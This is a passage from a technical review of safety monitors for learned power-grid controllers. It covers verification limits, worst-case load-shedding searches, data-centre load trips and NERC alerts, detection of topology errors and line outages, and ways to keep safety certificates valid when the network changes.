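d + 10 × max(0, d − 1)

where d is the load as a fraction of nominal. Everywhere in the box, d is at most 1, so the second term is zero and the network is perfect. At d = 1.05 it orders 1.55 instead of 1.05. Training never corrects the factor of 10, because no training example has d above 1.

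Each load must also stay within its own verified range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, and if even one reaches 101% of nominal, the proof no longer covers the grid, even if total demand has fallen. A monitor that relies on such a proof must therefore check each load separately.

### Finding bad cases for a switching network

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller closer to those a grid monitor would supervise. A neural network selects which lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high, and an optimisation program then adjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The paper examines how much load the grid might still have to disconnect.

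They model this as an attacker choosing the loads (within 25% of their base values), each line's fire risk, and the weight the network gives to fire risk, after which a defender adjusts the generators. To make the problem solvable, they simplify the power-flow equations in a way that can only understate the disconnected load, and they search for a local maximum. The result is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas Giraud and colleagues prove upper bounds on the size of violations.

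The search covered 12 neural networks on grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses, and took about 1 to 31 seconds. For all 12, it found a larger loss than the worst of 100 random samples. The loss was 3.6 times as large for the smallest network on the 24-bus grid and 1.4 times for the largest network on the 118-bus grid. The random baseline on the 118-bus grid may be too mild, because the researchers discarded samples for which the generator adjustment had no numerical solution.

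In the plotted 14-bus cases, the attacker mostly raised active demand and lowered reactive demand. An engineer would probably have tested high reactive demand, which usually strains a grid more. The researchers suggest that low reactive demand leads the controller to switch off more lines. If so, the dangerous loads depend on the controller as well as the grid, and a list of stressful cases written for human operators may omit them.

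Such a search is a good way for a monitor's designer to reject a controller or find gaps in an unsafe set. It can't certify anything, even inside the box, because it may miss a worse case.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

Large data centres can cause all four departures at once. They draw a lot of power, they cluster in a few places, their power electronics make them respond to voltage differently from other loads, and many react to the same event within a fraction of a second.

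On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid after a failed lightning arrester caused a fault on a 230 kV line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, gives the location only as the "Eastern Interconnection", but PJM places it in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to put the line back into service, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protection cleared each one correctly in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit during the faults.

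The data centres moved the load to their own backup supplies, as their owners had designed them to do. Utility equipment disconnected none of it. Some backup supplies return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, while others have to be switched back by hand. Many sites also have controls that count voltage dips and keep the load on backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. In this event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off it for hours.

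The loss of load raised frequency to 60.047 Hz, which was harmless, and voltage to 1.07 per unit, which operators corrected by disconnecting capacitor banks. The loss was tolerable, but NERC was concerned that operators had not anticipated it, because they had always planned for sudden losses of generation and not for losses of load this large.

A much larger event followed in the same zone on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a single line fault, again correctly cleared, caused 2,970 MW of data-centre load to disconnect. The resulting voltage rise caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW. The second wave resembles the Iberian cascade, except that loads disconnected instead of power plants.

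In a POWER Magazine commentary, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia attributes the common response to companies copying the same designs from site to site, which left thousands of devices with nearly identical settings. Savalia is an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services and has an interest in how regulators treat the industry, but this explanation goes against that interest.

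### What NERC has asked for

The January 2025 review recommended that grid companies require dynamic models of large loads, study how much load a fault could remove, account for that loss when setting automatic reclosing, and agree on how fast the load may return. NERC then issued recommendations in a Level 2 alert, which EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* dates to 2025. Responses to the alert showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

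In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger, Level 3 alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the seven actions themselves are not mandatory. Several of them match what a monitor needs:

- Planners should collect each site's expected power factor, its fastest changes in demand, and the settings at which it disconnects and returns.
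- They should work out how much more load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable.
- They should add credible losses of computational load to their contingency files, including reductions that customers initiate themselves.
- Growth, new settings or a new use, such as converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training, should trigger a fresh study.

The last item matters because a certificate can become invalid without any change to the grid's own equipment. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that these load reductions and oscillations happen within seconds, leaving little or no room for a real-time response. A fallback that relies on an operator's decision is therefore too slow, so the monitor has to keep enough margin beforehand.

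Binding rules are being developed but are incomplete. PJM says that FERC ordered NERC in July 2026 to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year, and that NERC's requirements for riding through voltage dips are not due until 2027. The first set passed its final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's filings include its own ride-through provisions (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*).

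Size thresholds also leave a gap. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes draft standards that apply to loads of at least 50 MW at 100 kV or above. Ten separate 40 MW sites with the same settings would fall below that threshold, but together they could remove 400 MW of demand.

### Adding such a load to the monitor

A data centre changes the contingency list because a line fault may remove the load as well as the line. Suppose area A contains a 90 MW data centre, and generators in areas A and B share any correction equally. If the data centre disconnects, the generators in each area cut their output by 45 MW. Area A then has 90 MW less demand but only 45 MW less generation, so it sends an extra 45 MW to area B.

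If a fault on one of the three lines causes the data centre to disconnect, the usual transfer of 180 MW rises to 225 MW on the two remaining lines, or about 113 MW each. The ordinary N-1 limit on the transfer was 200 MW. Adding the combined event to the contingency list lowers it to 155 MW.

If the same data centre were in B, disconnecting it would reduce the transfer by 45 MW and relieve the lines, although the voltage would rise. The lines would be at risk when it reconnected. Assuming that a site with unknown settings disconnects is therefore not always cautious. Savalia reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners to assume this when settings are in doubt, for any voltage below 0.75 per unit lasting 20 milliseconds or more. This assumption suits a study of lost load, but a monitor should test each nearby fault twice, once with the data centre disconnecting and once with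 it staying connected.

The disturbance bound has to change too. The original monitor was designed for a transfer that climbs by at most 2 MW a second, so it reserved 70 MW for 35 seconds of climbing. If the data centre in B returns within ten seconds, the transfer climbs by an extra 4.5 MW a second. Raising the bound to 6.5 MW a second for the full 35 seconds would reserve about 228 MW of the lines' 300 MW and lower the trigger threshold from 230 MW to about 72 MW. But the data centre can return only once in that time. Adding its return to the old bound as a single 45 MW step gives a threshold of 185 MW, which is still above the usual transfer. This threshold is valid only if the monitor has the site's size and no second site can return in the same 35 seconds.

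The state should also include the dip counter. After two dips within a minute, one more may send a data centre to backup power for hours, yet the flows and voltages can look the same as if no dips had occurred. Reclosing a line onto a fault causes such a dip. A monitor that tracks the count could block a learned controller from reclosing a line until the minute has passed.

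## Detecting that the model no longer fits

When a monitor's network model is wrong, readings from the real grid usually stop matching it. Detecting the mismatch requires more readings than unknowns, because with equal numbers, some set of voltages and flows will normally fit the readings exactly, even if the topology is wrong. Control rooms already test for such mismatches, but mainly to find faulty meters.

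### From breaker positions to a model

In each substation, the topology processor merges conductors joined by closed switches into one bus, then adds every line whose switches are closed at both ends. One wrong switch position can therefore split a bus, merge two buses, remove a line or add one.

The finished model no longer contains the breakers, so the state estimator cannot use a measurement of the current through one. Abur, Kezunovic and Meliopoulos (2002), in *Enhanced State Estimation by Advanced Substation Monitoring*, use these measurements inside the substation, before the data reach the control centre. Their program checks each connection in three ways:

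- If current flows through a connection whose status is "open", the program changes the status to "closed".
- If the current is zero for two readings in a row and the voltages at the two ends differ, the program sets the status to "open".
- If the current is zero and the voltages are equal, the program leaves the status alone.

The last case is ambiguous because a closed breaker carrying no current looks the same as an open one. The program also warns the operator when currents or voltages change without reported switching, although a distant fault can also cause such changes.

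### Testing whether the readings agree

The state estimator usually works by weighted least squares. It looks for the state x that minimises

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value the model predicts for it and σᵢ is the meter's standard deviation. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) is called a residual.

*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (Asefi, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard checks on the result. If the model is right and the errors are ordinary noise, J follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a limit that J should rarely exceed. If J exceeds it, the program divides each residual by its expected spread and flags the reading with the largest ratio if that ratio is above 3. The usual next step is to discard that reading and estimate again.

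When the model has a breaker position wrong, this procedure can flag a series of working meters as faulty. Suppose the three-line network has a meter on each line and one on the total transfer, all with a standard deviation of 3 MW. Line 3 is out but the model still includes it, and the total transfer is 120 MW. Without noise, the line meters read 60, 60 and 0 MW. The model's only unknown is the total transfer, and it assigns a third of that to each line.

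The best fit is 120 MW, or 40 MW a line, which makes J about 267. With three surplus readings, J should exceed 11.3 only 1% of the time, so the program starts discarding readings:

| Round | Readings in use | Estimated transfer | Largest scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 60, 0 and a total of 120 MW | 120 MW | 13.9, on line 3 |
| 2 | 60, 60 and a total of 120 MW | 131 MW | 8.5, on the total |
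| 3 | 60 and 60 MW | 180 MW | 0 |

The program has now discarded the two correct readings that revealed the outage, and the remaining readings fit the outdated model perfectly. The monitor therefore reports that 180 MW is flowing securely over three lines, although only two are in service and losing either would overload the other.

A larger network has more readings that can reveal the error, but the pattern is similar. Abur and colleagues simulated an unreported line outage on a 30-bus network. The active-power readings on that line and its neighbour differed from the model by 64 and 63 times their expected spread, although the mistake was in the breaker status. For an unreported split of a substation into two buses, the largest scaled residual for active power was only 2.7, below the alarm level. The largest for reactive power was 4.5, so a monitor that tested only active power would have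 missed the split.

A cluster of suspect readings around one substation is a better sign of a topology error than any single residual. A monitor should count the readings that the estimator discards and treat several in one place as a possible switching event.

### Treating the breaker position as unknown

Abur and colleagues use such clusters to decide which substations to model in detail. Their program first runs an ordinary estimate and picks the substations with the most suspect readings. It then adds the breakers in those substations to the model and treats the flow through each as another unknown. A closed breaker should have no voltage difference across it, and an open one should have no flow. The program imposes the voltage condition as a soft constraint, so the readings can override it. In the line-outage case, the estimated flow through the wrongly reported breaker was 0.1 on the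 program's normalised scale, compared with about 130 for the neighbouring breakers, so the program correctly classified it as open.

The difficult step is choosing the right substation. In a test on 50 simulated topology errors, an older method that simply counted suspect readings found the right one in 34. According to the published case list, it located all 25 errors in which a closed breaker appeared as open, but only 9 of the 25 in which an open breaker appeared as closed. The second kind includes unreported outages, which usually make the grid look safer than it is.

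The best new method found the right place in all 50 cases. It considered only the most suspect readings, adjusted for the number of readings at each bus, and expanded up to three substations instead of one. That result is probably optimistic because the team compared eight methods on the same 50 cases and used error-free readings.

Recent estimators treat the topology as unknown from the start. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) uses prior information about the state to estimate the state and topology together, and tests this method with false status data for two random lines. The estimators in *Graph Signal Estimation With Unknown Topology* (2026) infer the topology from measurements, using 20 candidate topologies for each test network. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems*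 (2026) trains a neural network to recognise the 84 topologies that nine switches can create on a 240-node local network.

A list of candidates makes the search manageable, but it leaves out some events. If a conductor breaks between two switches, the true topology may not be among the 84 candidates, in which case a program that must choose one of them will choose wrongly. The monitor should also test whether the best candidate fits, like the earlier check for an empty set of models.

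### How large the error has to be

Suppose one of the three lines has an unreported outage and the monitor knows the total transfer P exactly. A metered line then carries P/2 where the model predicts P/3, a gap of P/6. If the meter's error has a standard deviation of 3 MW and the alarm level is three standard deviations, or 9 MW, the gap exceeds it only when P is above 54 MW.

Noise makes the boundary gradual:

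| Transfer | Expected flow | Actual flow | Gap | Chance that one reading raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MW | 4 MW | 6 MW | 2 MW | 1% |
| 54 MW | 18 MW | 27 MW | 9 MW | 50% |
| 100 MW | 33 MW | 50 MW | 17 MW | 99.5% |
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | 30 MW | almost 100% |

Missing the outage at 12 MW does no immediate harm, because a single line can carry that transfer. The grid violates N-1 only above 100 MW, where the gap is easy to see. This is partly luck, because with a standard deviation of 6 MW, the gap would not exceed the alarm level until the transfer reached 108 MW, when the grid would already be insecure. A designer should therefore calculate, for each important outage, whether the gap would exceed the alarm level before the grid became insecure.

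Averaging helps when the noise is independent from one reading to the next. The average of 21 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.65 MW, so even a 2 MW gap reaches the alarm level. According to *Line Outage Impact Factor (LOIF)* by Flores, Sang and McGarry (2026), conventional telemetry delivers a reading every two to four seconds. At the slower rate, collecting 21 readings takes about 84 seconds. Averaging does not remove a constant meter error, and a constant error of 2 MW would look the same as the outage.

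The alarm level also determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Normal noise exceeds three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, which at one reading every four seconds means about 58 false alarms a day from a single meter. There are two simple ways to reduce this:

- Raising the level to five standard deviations cuts false alarms to about one in 80 days, but the gap then reaches the alarm level only at 90 MW.
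- Requiring two consecutive readings beyond three standard deviations in the same direction cuts them to about one in 13 days and adds four seconds. At 54 MW, though, a given pair of readings raises the alarm only 25% of the time.

With a thousand meters, the second rule still produces about 79 false alarms a day, so large networks need tests that combine readings.

*Fast Distribution Grid Line Outage Identification with μPMU* (2018) fixes the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, then minimises the expected detection delay within that limit. A detection rate is not very informative without a false-alarm rate because, as *Location Identification of Power Line Outages Using PMU Measurements with Bad Data* (2015) points out, a method can trivially achieve a high detection rate by raising many false alarms.

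### Topologies that no test can separate

Taking more readings over time does not help if two topologies produce the same readings. Suppose the only meter is on line 1 and it shows 60 MW. That fits both a transfer of 180 MW over three lines and a transfer of 120 MW over two. Measuring the voltage angle between A and B adds no information, because the flow on line 1 and that line's reactance determine the angle, which is 0.18 radians in both cases.

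When two cases give exactly the same readings, including the same noise, any test raises an alarm equally often in both. Wan and colleagues prove this limit for admitting unsafe actions. A meter on the total transfer would distinguish the two cases, since it would show 180 MW in one and 120 MW in the other. It still could not show whether line 2 or line 3 was out, because the lines are identical. This would matter if their ratings differed.

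Flores and colleagues use two conditions to choose where to put meters. An outage counts as detectable from a metered line only if it changes that line's flow by at least 10% and the change differs by at least 10 percentage points from the change any other outage would cause. On their 1,664-bus test network, the outages of lines 5 and 6 both change the flow on line 1 by 6.0091 MW. No analysis of that flow alone can distinguish the two outages, so the monitor needs a meter elsewhere.

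A monitor can also report how certain each connection is. In *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2026) score how strongly the data support each inferred connection in a local distribution network compared with feasible alternatives. They report reconstructing over 95% of the topology correctly. For a monitor, the individual scores are more useful than the overall accuracy because they show which connections are in doubt.

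### Outage detection from phasor measurements

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) records voltages and currents, including their phase angles, 30 to 120 times a second and time-stamps them with a GPS clock. Measurements this frequent can reveal an outage through the disturbance it causes, without a breaker report.

Yang, Chen and Zhai (2019), in *A Control Chart Approach to Power System Line Outage Detection*, keep a running score W for every outage on a list. For each new sample, the program calculates how much better the latest change in angles fits the network with that line out than the network with every line in service. This number, Z, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. The score then becomes

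new W = max(0, W + Z)

and the program raises an alarm when any score reaches

c = ln(N × p)

where N is the average number of samples the operator will accept between false alarms and p is the number of PMUs. One false alarm a day with 39 PMUs and 30 samples a second gives c = 18.4.

Because of the logarithm, lowering the false-alarm rate adds little delay when the signal is strong. Going from one false alarm an hour to one a month raises c by only 6.6. The extra delay is about 0.1 seconds if an outage adds 2 to its score with each sample, but 11 seconds if it adds only 0.02, and the disturbance may have died away by then.

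*Dynamic Power Systems Line Outage Detection Using Particle Filter* (2021) adds an estimate of how each generator responds to the outage. Both methods come from simulations, and the results below allow one false alarm in 30 days:

| Method | Network | PMUs | Outages detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 39 buses | 10 | Three examined in detail, all detected | 0.004 to 0.5 s |
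| *Particle Filter* | 39 buses | 10 | 28 of 35 in over 90% of runs | Mostly within 0.2 s |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,383 buses | 1,000 | 5 of 8 | 1.4 to 6.8 s |

On the large network, Yang and colleagues still missed the same three outages with a more sensitive threshold that allowed one false alarm an hour. The outages that the particle-filter method missed barely disturbed the generators, perhaps because the lines served buses with almost no load. As in the 12 MW example, such an outage can go unnoticed until demand grows. The residual tests therefore complement PMUs, because they can still find the error later, when the line would be carrying more power.

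Locating the outage is harder than detecting it. When Yang and colleagues' program identified the wrong line, it was often a neighbour of the right one. A monitor that loads new limits based on that result could then be using another wrong model.

### Learned detectors

Flores and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the missing line from power flows on selected lines. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.99 on a 30-bus network with 9 metered lines but only 0.83 on a 1,664-bus network with 567 metered lines. Metering 895 lines on the larger network raised the score to 0.86.

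In these tests, loads varied by only 5% in either direction, far less than demand varies over a day. The researchers also left out 374 of the large network's 2,462 line outages because the power-flow calculation found no solution for them. They argue that a real network, designed to meet N-1, would not normally have such outages. But a monitor has to work when the network no longer meets N-1, so the omitted cases may include some of the most important ones.

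*Increasing Line Outage Localization Performance with Ensemble Classifiers* (Flores, Sang and McGarry, 2026) compares several classifiers on a 150-bus network. All of them scored about 0.83 with four metered lines chosen by the paper's best selection method. Metering 30 lines raised the score to 0.90, and metering 66 made it nearly perfect. Once a few well-placed meters were available, adding meters helped more than changing the algorithm.

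A classifier also cannot correctly label an event outside its training categories. In *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (Hu and Cheng, 2025), accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.9% when a new type of event appeared. If a sixth of the test events were new and the classifier mislabeled all of them, accuracy would fall by about this much.

Hu and Cheng's alternative trains a neural network to reproduce five-second windows of normal PMU data. The detector flags an event when the network reproduces a window badly, so it can catch unexpected disturbances unlike any it has seen. It does not replace a topology check, because it subtracts each window's average from the voltages and currents, which removes any lasting shift from windows that lie entirely after an outage. If the detector misses the initial disturbance, it may never detect the outage.

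### The time budget

Detection is useful only if the fallback can take over before the state leaves the true recoverable set. If the transfer is P, it climbs at rate r, and the recoverable set ends at L in the network as it now is, then

wait for the next check + detection + computation + switching < (L − P) / r

Suppose the transfer is 60 MW and rising by 10 MW a minute when one of the three lines trips without a report. The true N-1 limit is now 100 MW. If this is also the edge of the recoverable set, four minutes remain before the system leaves it. If assessments run every five minutes and the trip is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the next assessment starts too late one time in five. If computation and switching take another minute, the response comes too late two times in five.

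A lower starting point does not always give the monitor more time. A transfer that starts at 20 MW takes eight minutes to reach the limit. With the meters described above, however, the gap does not reach the alarm level until 54 MW, so only the last 4.6 minutes are reliably useful.

If the transfer climbs by 2 MW a second, as in the original monitor's design, it goes from 60 to 100 MW in 20 seconds. The fallback needs 15 seconds to halt the climb, which leaves five for detection, computation and switching. Conventional telemetry might deliver only one reading in those five seconds. A PMU method that takes half a second would leave 4.5 seconds for computation and switching, but only if the monitor acts on the alarm immediately instead of waiting for its next 10-second check.

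The time available for detection also depends on which limit the grid would reach first. *On PMU Location Selection for Line Outage Detection in Wide-area Transmission Networks* (2012) notes that an overheated line often takes minutes to trip after the outage that overloaded it, whereas phase angles typically settle within a few seconds. A detector fast enough for overheating may be much too slow for voltage limits or loss of synchronism.

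### Other causes of an alarm

A faulty meter, a wrong line parameter or a false assumption unrelated to switching can also cause an alarm, so an alarm does not prove that the topology has changed. Most estimators assume, for example, that the three phases of the alternating-current supply carry equal loads. Abur and colleagues simulated a network in which one phase carried 60% of the load on each of the others, and ran an estimator that used readings from a single phase. J rose to 159, above its limit of 139, and the estimator flagged four readings as bad. At 70%, J was 131 and there was no alarm, although the voltage estimates were already wrong by up to 0.025 per unit.

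A sudden change in demand, by contrast, does not trigger the residual tests. Asefi and colleagues explain that weighted least squares uses only the current set of readings, which still agree with one another after a load changes. A forecasting estimator can detect the change because it predicts the next state from recent ones and compares the prediction with the new readings. An attacker who alters several readings so that they still agree with one another can also keep the residuals unchanged, and the forecast error then looks much like that of a real load change. Asefi and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish attacks from load changes and test it on a 14-bus network.

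The monitor therefore needs a separate check for whether demand has left the verified range, comparing each load, its power factor and its rate of change with the values the verification covered. Errors in the estimates can make this check wrong. In the worked example, the unreported outage led the estimator to report a transfer of 180 MW instead of the true 120 MW, so a range check could have signalled a rise in demand that never happened.

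## Keeping a guarantee through a change

After an alarm, the monitor has to decide which controller may act while the network model is in doubt. Its options depend on what the designer prepared beforehand. There are five main approaches, which a designer can combine.

| Response | What still holds after a change | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for every listed network | Safety in every listed topology and load range, even if nobody notices the change | Lower transfers at all times | The change is not on the list |
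| A library of certificates | Safety, if the state lies in the new recoverable set | One verification per configuration | The monitor loads the wrong certificate, or loads the right one too late |
| Verification at run time | Safety of each plan under the current model | Heavy computation at every step | The model is stale |
| Diagnosis and update | Nothing certain until the update is complete | Seconds to minutes with an old model | The diagnosis is wrong or too slow |
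| Local protection, load shedding, operators | Protection of individual equipment | Lost supply | The action spreads the disturbance |

### One set for every listed network

The simplest way to prepare is to compute one set of states that is safe for every listed topology and load range, and to use it all the time. The monitor then doesn't have to detect a listed change.

On the three-line network, the N-1 limit is 200 MW with all lines in service and 100 MW with one out. If a line may be out without the monitor detecting it, the limit must always be 100 MW, which is also the N-2 limit. Generators in B must then replace 80 MW of the usual 180 MW transfer. If their power costs €10 more per MWh than power from A, the precaution costs about €7 million a year.

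Computing a recoverable set for each topology and keeping only the states common to all of them does not always preserve the guarantee when the topology changes. Suppose a system has two variables, p and q. In topology 1 the fallback can recover from p up to 10 and q up to 2, and in topology 2 from p up to 2 and q up to 10. If neither variable exceeds 2, the state is recoverable in both. But in topology 1 the fallback may let p rise to 5 on the way back to normal, which is harmless there. If the system changes to topology 2 while p is 5, the fallback can no longer return it to normal.

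The designer therefore needs a set that the system never leaves under the fallback in any listed topology. *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems* (2024) obtains one from a barrier function that all modes share. The function keeps its safe sign between switches and at each switch, and so, by induction, at all times.

In *A Framework for Robust Assessment of Power Grid Stability and Resiliency*, Vu and Turitsyn (2015) built a certificate of this type for transmission grids. The flow on each line depends on the sine of the difference in voltage angle between its ends, which makes the equations nonlinear. While that difference stays within 90 degrees, two straight lines bound how far the sine can move from its normal value. The method searches for an energy-like function that falls for any behaviour between those bounds. Because the bounds depend only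 on the largest normal angle difference allowed, one function covers a range of generation and demand. In the paper's two-bus example, that range includes every transfer up to half the line's theoretical maximum, in either direction.

The same approach covers the trip of any single line if the line returns to service within a calculated time. A lasting outage changes the equations and needs a new certificate. The model holds voltages constant, so it could not have ruled out the Iberian cascade. The test is inconclusive for states outside the certified region.

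*When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (2026) derives a related certificate for the sudden loss of large computing loads. The calculation involves solving at most two convex optimisation problems per line, which computers can do reliably. The paper describes its model as deliberately restricted and its safety region as deliberately conservative, and recommends a more physical model of generator and load controls before anyone bases purchasing decisions on the results.

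### A library of certificates

A library stores one certificate per configuration, and the monitor loads the one that matches the network's current configuration. The N-1 limit on the three-line network can then stay at 200 MW until a line is out.

The number of certificates grows quickly with the number of lines that can be out at once. A network of 186 lines has 187 configurations with at most one line out, 17,392 with at most two and over a million with at most three. Dividing demand into ten ranges multiplies each figure by ten. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one controller for a robot with two state variables. At that rate, 17,392 certificates would take more than three years on one machine, and a grid certificate is much harder to compute.

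Even the right certificate gives no guarantee if the present state is outside its recoverable set. In the earlier example, the trip happened at 180 MW, but the recoverable set with two lines ends at 170 MW. The switch between certificates therefore needs its own proof.

Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, prove safety for a controller that switches between several certificates of the same system. The controller may switch only when the state lies in both the old and the new safe set, and when it has little room for action left under the old certificate and clearly more under the new one. The gap between these two thresholds prevents infinitely many switches in a short time. The resulting safe region is the union of the individual safe sets.

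A topology change is harder to handle because the controller cannot choose when a line fails, and because flows and voltages jump when the line opens. Jiang and Clark's proof relies on the state being the same just before and just after the switch, so a grid monitor has to test the state after the jump.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) states a condition closer to what a grid needs. Whatever the disturbance, each action must keep the system safe if the mode stays the same and put the next state inside the new certificate's set if the mode changes. In that paper, the state determines when the mode changes, but a power line can trip in any state, so a grid monitor would have to apply the condition in every state.

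This removes much of the library's advantage for sudden trips. To be ready for one trip at any moment, the three-line network must stay within 170 MW even with all lines in service. A single robust set for the same two topologies would have the same limit. A library helps more when the operator plans the change or has time to adjust between changes.

*Invariance in Constrained Switching* (2017) describes the second case with a graph of permitted changes, in which each node has its own invariant set. On the three-line network, the recoverable set with only one line left ends at 70 MW. If two trips could happen together, the designer would have to keep the limit at 70 MW at all times. But if trips are always at least 80 seconds apart, the limit with all lines in service can stay at 170 MW. After a first trip at 170 MW, the transfer climbs to 200 MW before the fallback stops it 15 seconds later.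 If the fallback then lowers the transfer by 2 MW a second, it reaches 70 MW after another 65 seconds, just in time for the earliest possible second trip.

The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time. In a storm, or when one trip overloads the next line, nobody can guarantee a dwell time of 80 seconds. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) finds that dwell time can soften the disturbance from a switch but cannot make up for incompatible modes. For example, if the generators in B can lower the transfer only to 90 MW, no dwell time will bring it to 70 MW.

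### Assembling the safe region at run time

A monitor can also store results for small ranges of conditions and combine only those that are currently relevant. Jäger and colleagues' October 2026 design does this for a robot that must stay within 1 metre of a path. The condition that varies is the path's curvature, and the fallback is a simple steering controller.

Before the robot runs, engineers carry out three steps:

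1. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow bins, such as 0.85 to 0.95 per metre.
2. They find a core region around the path in which the fallback is stable for every curvature.
3. For each bin, they divide the possible states into cells. They accept a cell if every trajectory from it stays within 1 metre of the path and reaches the core within 3.5 seconds. Otherwise, they split the cell and try again, up to a fixed depth.

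At run time, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot may meet during a recovery and finds the states that are safe in all the matching bins. It then predicts the state that the learned controller's action would produce. The action is admissible if that state is one of these safe states.

The monitor can have several fallbacks, each with its own stored regions, and only one needs to pass the test. If none passes, the monitor switches to the fallback that passed at the previous step. It can later change to a faster fallback whose region contains the predicted state, and it returns control to the learned controller once the robot is in the core. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) suggests using dwell time to decide when to return control, but Jäger and colleagues consider a fixed waiting time too conservative.

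Decisions take only 0.028 ms on average because most of the work is done in advance. In 4,000 simulated runs with deliberately reversed steering, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. On the real robot, deviations reached 11 metres when the monitor looked only one control step ahead. Looking ten steps ahead was enough with either fallback alone, but with both available, 3 of 43 interventions broke the limit. The paper links these violations to switches between fallbacks. Looking fifteen steps ahead kept every deviation below 0.7 metres. The extra steps are a margin found by testing, and the proof does not cover the effects that made them necessary, such as wheel slip.

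The proof also has a gap that matters for grids. The paper claims that the combined region remains safe if the curvature moves from one bin to another during a recovery, but each stored calculation follows the robot within a single bin. As in the example with p and q, a recovery that is safe in one bin can pass through states that are unsafe in another. This may rarely matter for the robot, since the simulated paths changed curvature without causing a violation. But a line trip during a grid's recovery could be much more abrupt than those changes in curvature.

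Jäger and colleagues have not tested the design on a grid. A grid version could use topologies and load ranges as bins. If the monitor did not know whether one of the three lines was in service, it would combine the regions for both cases and use a limit of 170 MW instead of 270 MW. Uncertainty about a breaker's status would therefore tighten the limit automatically. The stored regions would be the hard part, because dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical with more than a few variables.

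### Checking each plan with the current model

The Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues needs no stored regions. It checks a complete plan for returning to safety at every step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback adds further commands, so that the plan ends in a state the system can hold.
3. The monitor simulates the plan with its current model. If there are disturbances, it computes reachable sets instead.
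4. If the plan is safe throughout and after it ends, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command from the plan it already has.

The guarantee holds because the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor only ever replaces it with another safe plan. The system therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. If a check takes too long, the monitor stops it and continues with the stored plan, so a timeout reduces performance but not safety.

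In one test, 15 simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle, guided by neural networks that were unsafe on their own. With the monitor, the aircraft never came closer than 1,500.5 feet; the minimum allowed was 1,500. As in the microgrid test, this margin leaves almost no room for an error in the model.

On a grid, an out-of-date network model breaks the guarantee, because the monitor may accept a plan that overloads the lines in service. Using the stored plan after a timeout is no longer safe either, because that plan was also checked on the old network. To prevent both problems, the monitor would have to check every plan against each listed outage at each moment of the plan.

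A grid also can't repeat the last command forever, which the basic design assumes is possible. If generators hold a fixed output while demand changes, frequency drifts. The plan has to end in a state that the ordinary frequency and voltage controllers can maintain, and someone has to verify those controllers.

Computation time also limits the method. Computing reachable sets for seven simple robots took about 2 ms, but the calculation for the 39-bus grid described earlier took eight minutes to cover 2.5 seconds. Run-time checks are practical for line loading, where outage factors make the calculation fast, but much less practical for voltage and synchronism.

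### Updating the model and controller after a diagnosis

None of these methods repairs a wrong model. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *AURORA*, describe a system that does. It controls large systems by means of a reduced model, which has far fewer variables than the original. When performance drops, it looks for one of three causes:

- If the model still predicts well, the controller is at fault and needs retuning.
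- If the model predicts badly and the system moves in ways the model cannot represent, the model needs more variables.
- If the model predicts increasingly badly but has the right variables, its parameters have drifted and need new values.

A language model writes and tests the new design offline, while the old controller keeps running. In tests with deliberate faults, the diagnosis was right 91% of the time overall and 84% of the time for drifting parameters. A wrong diagnosis usually led to another cycle.

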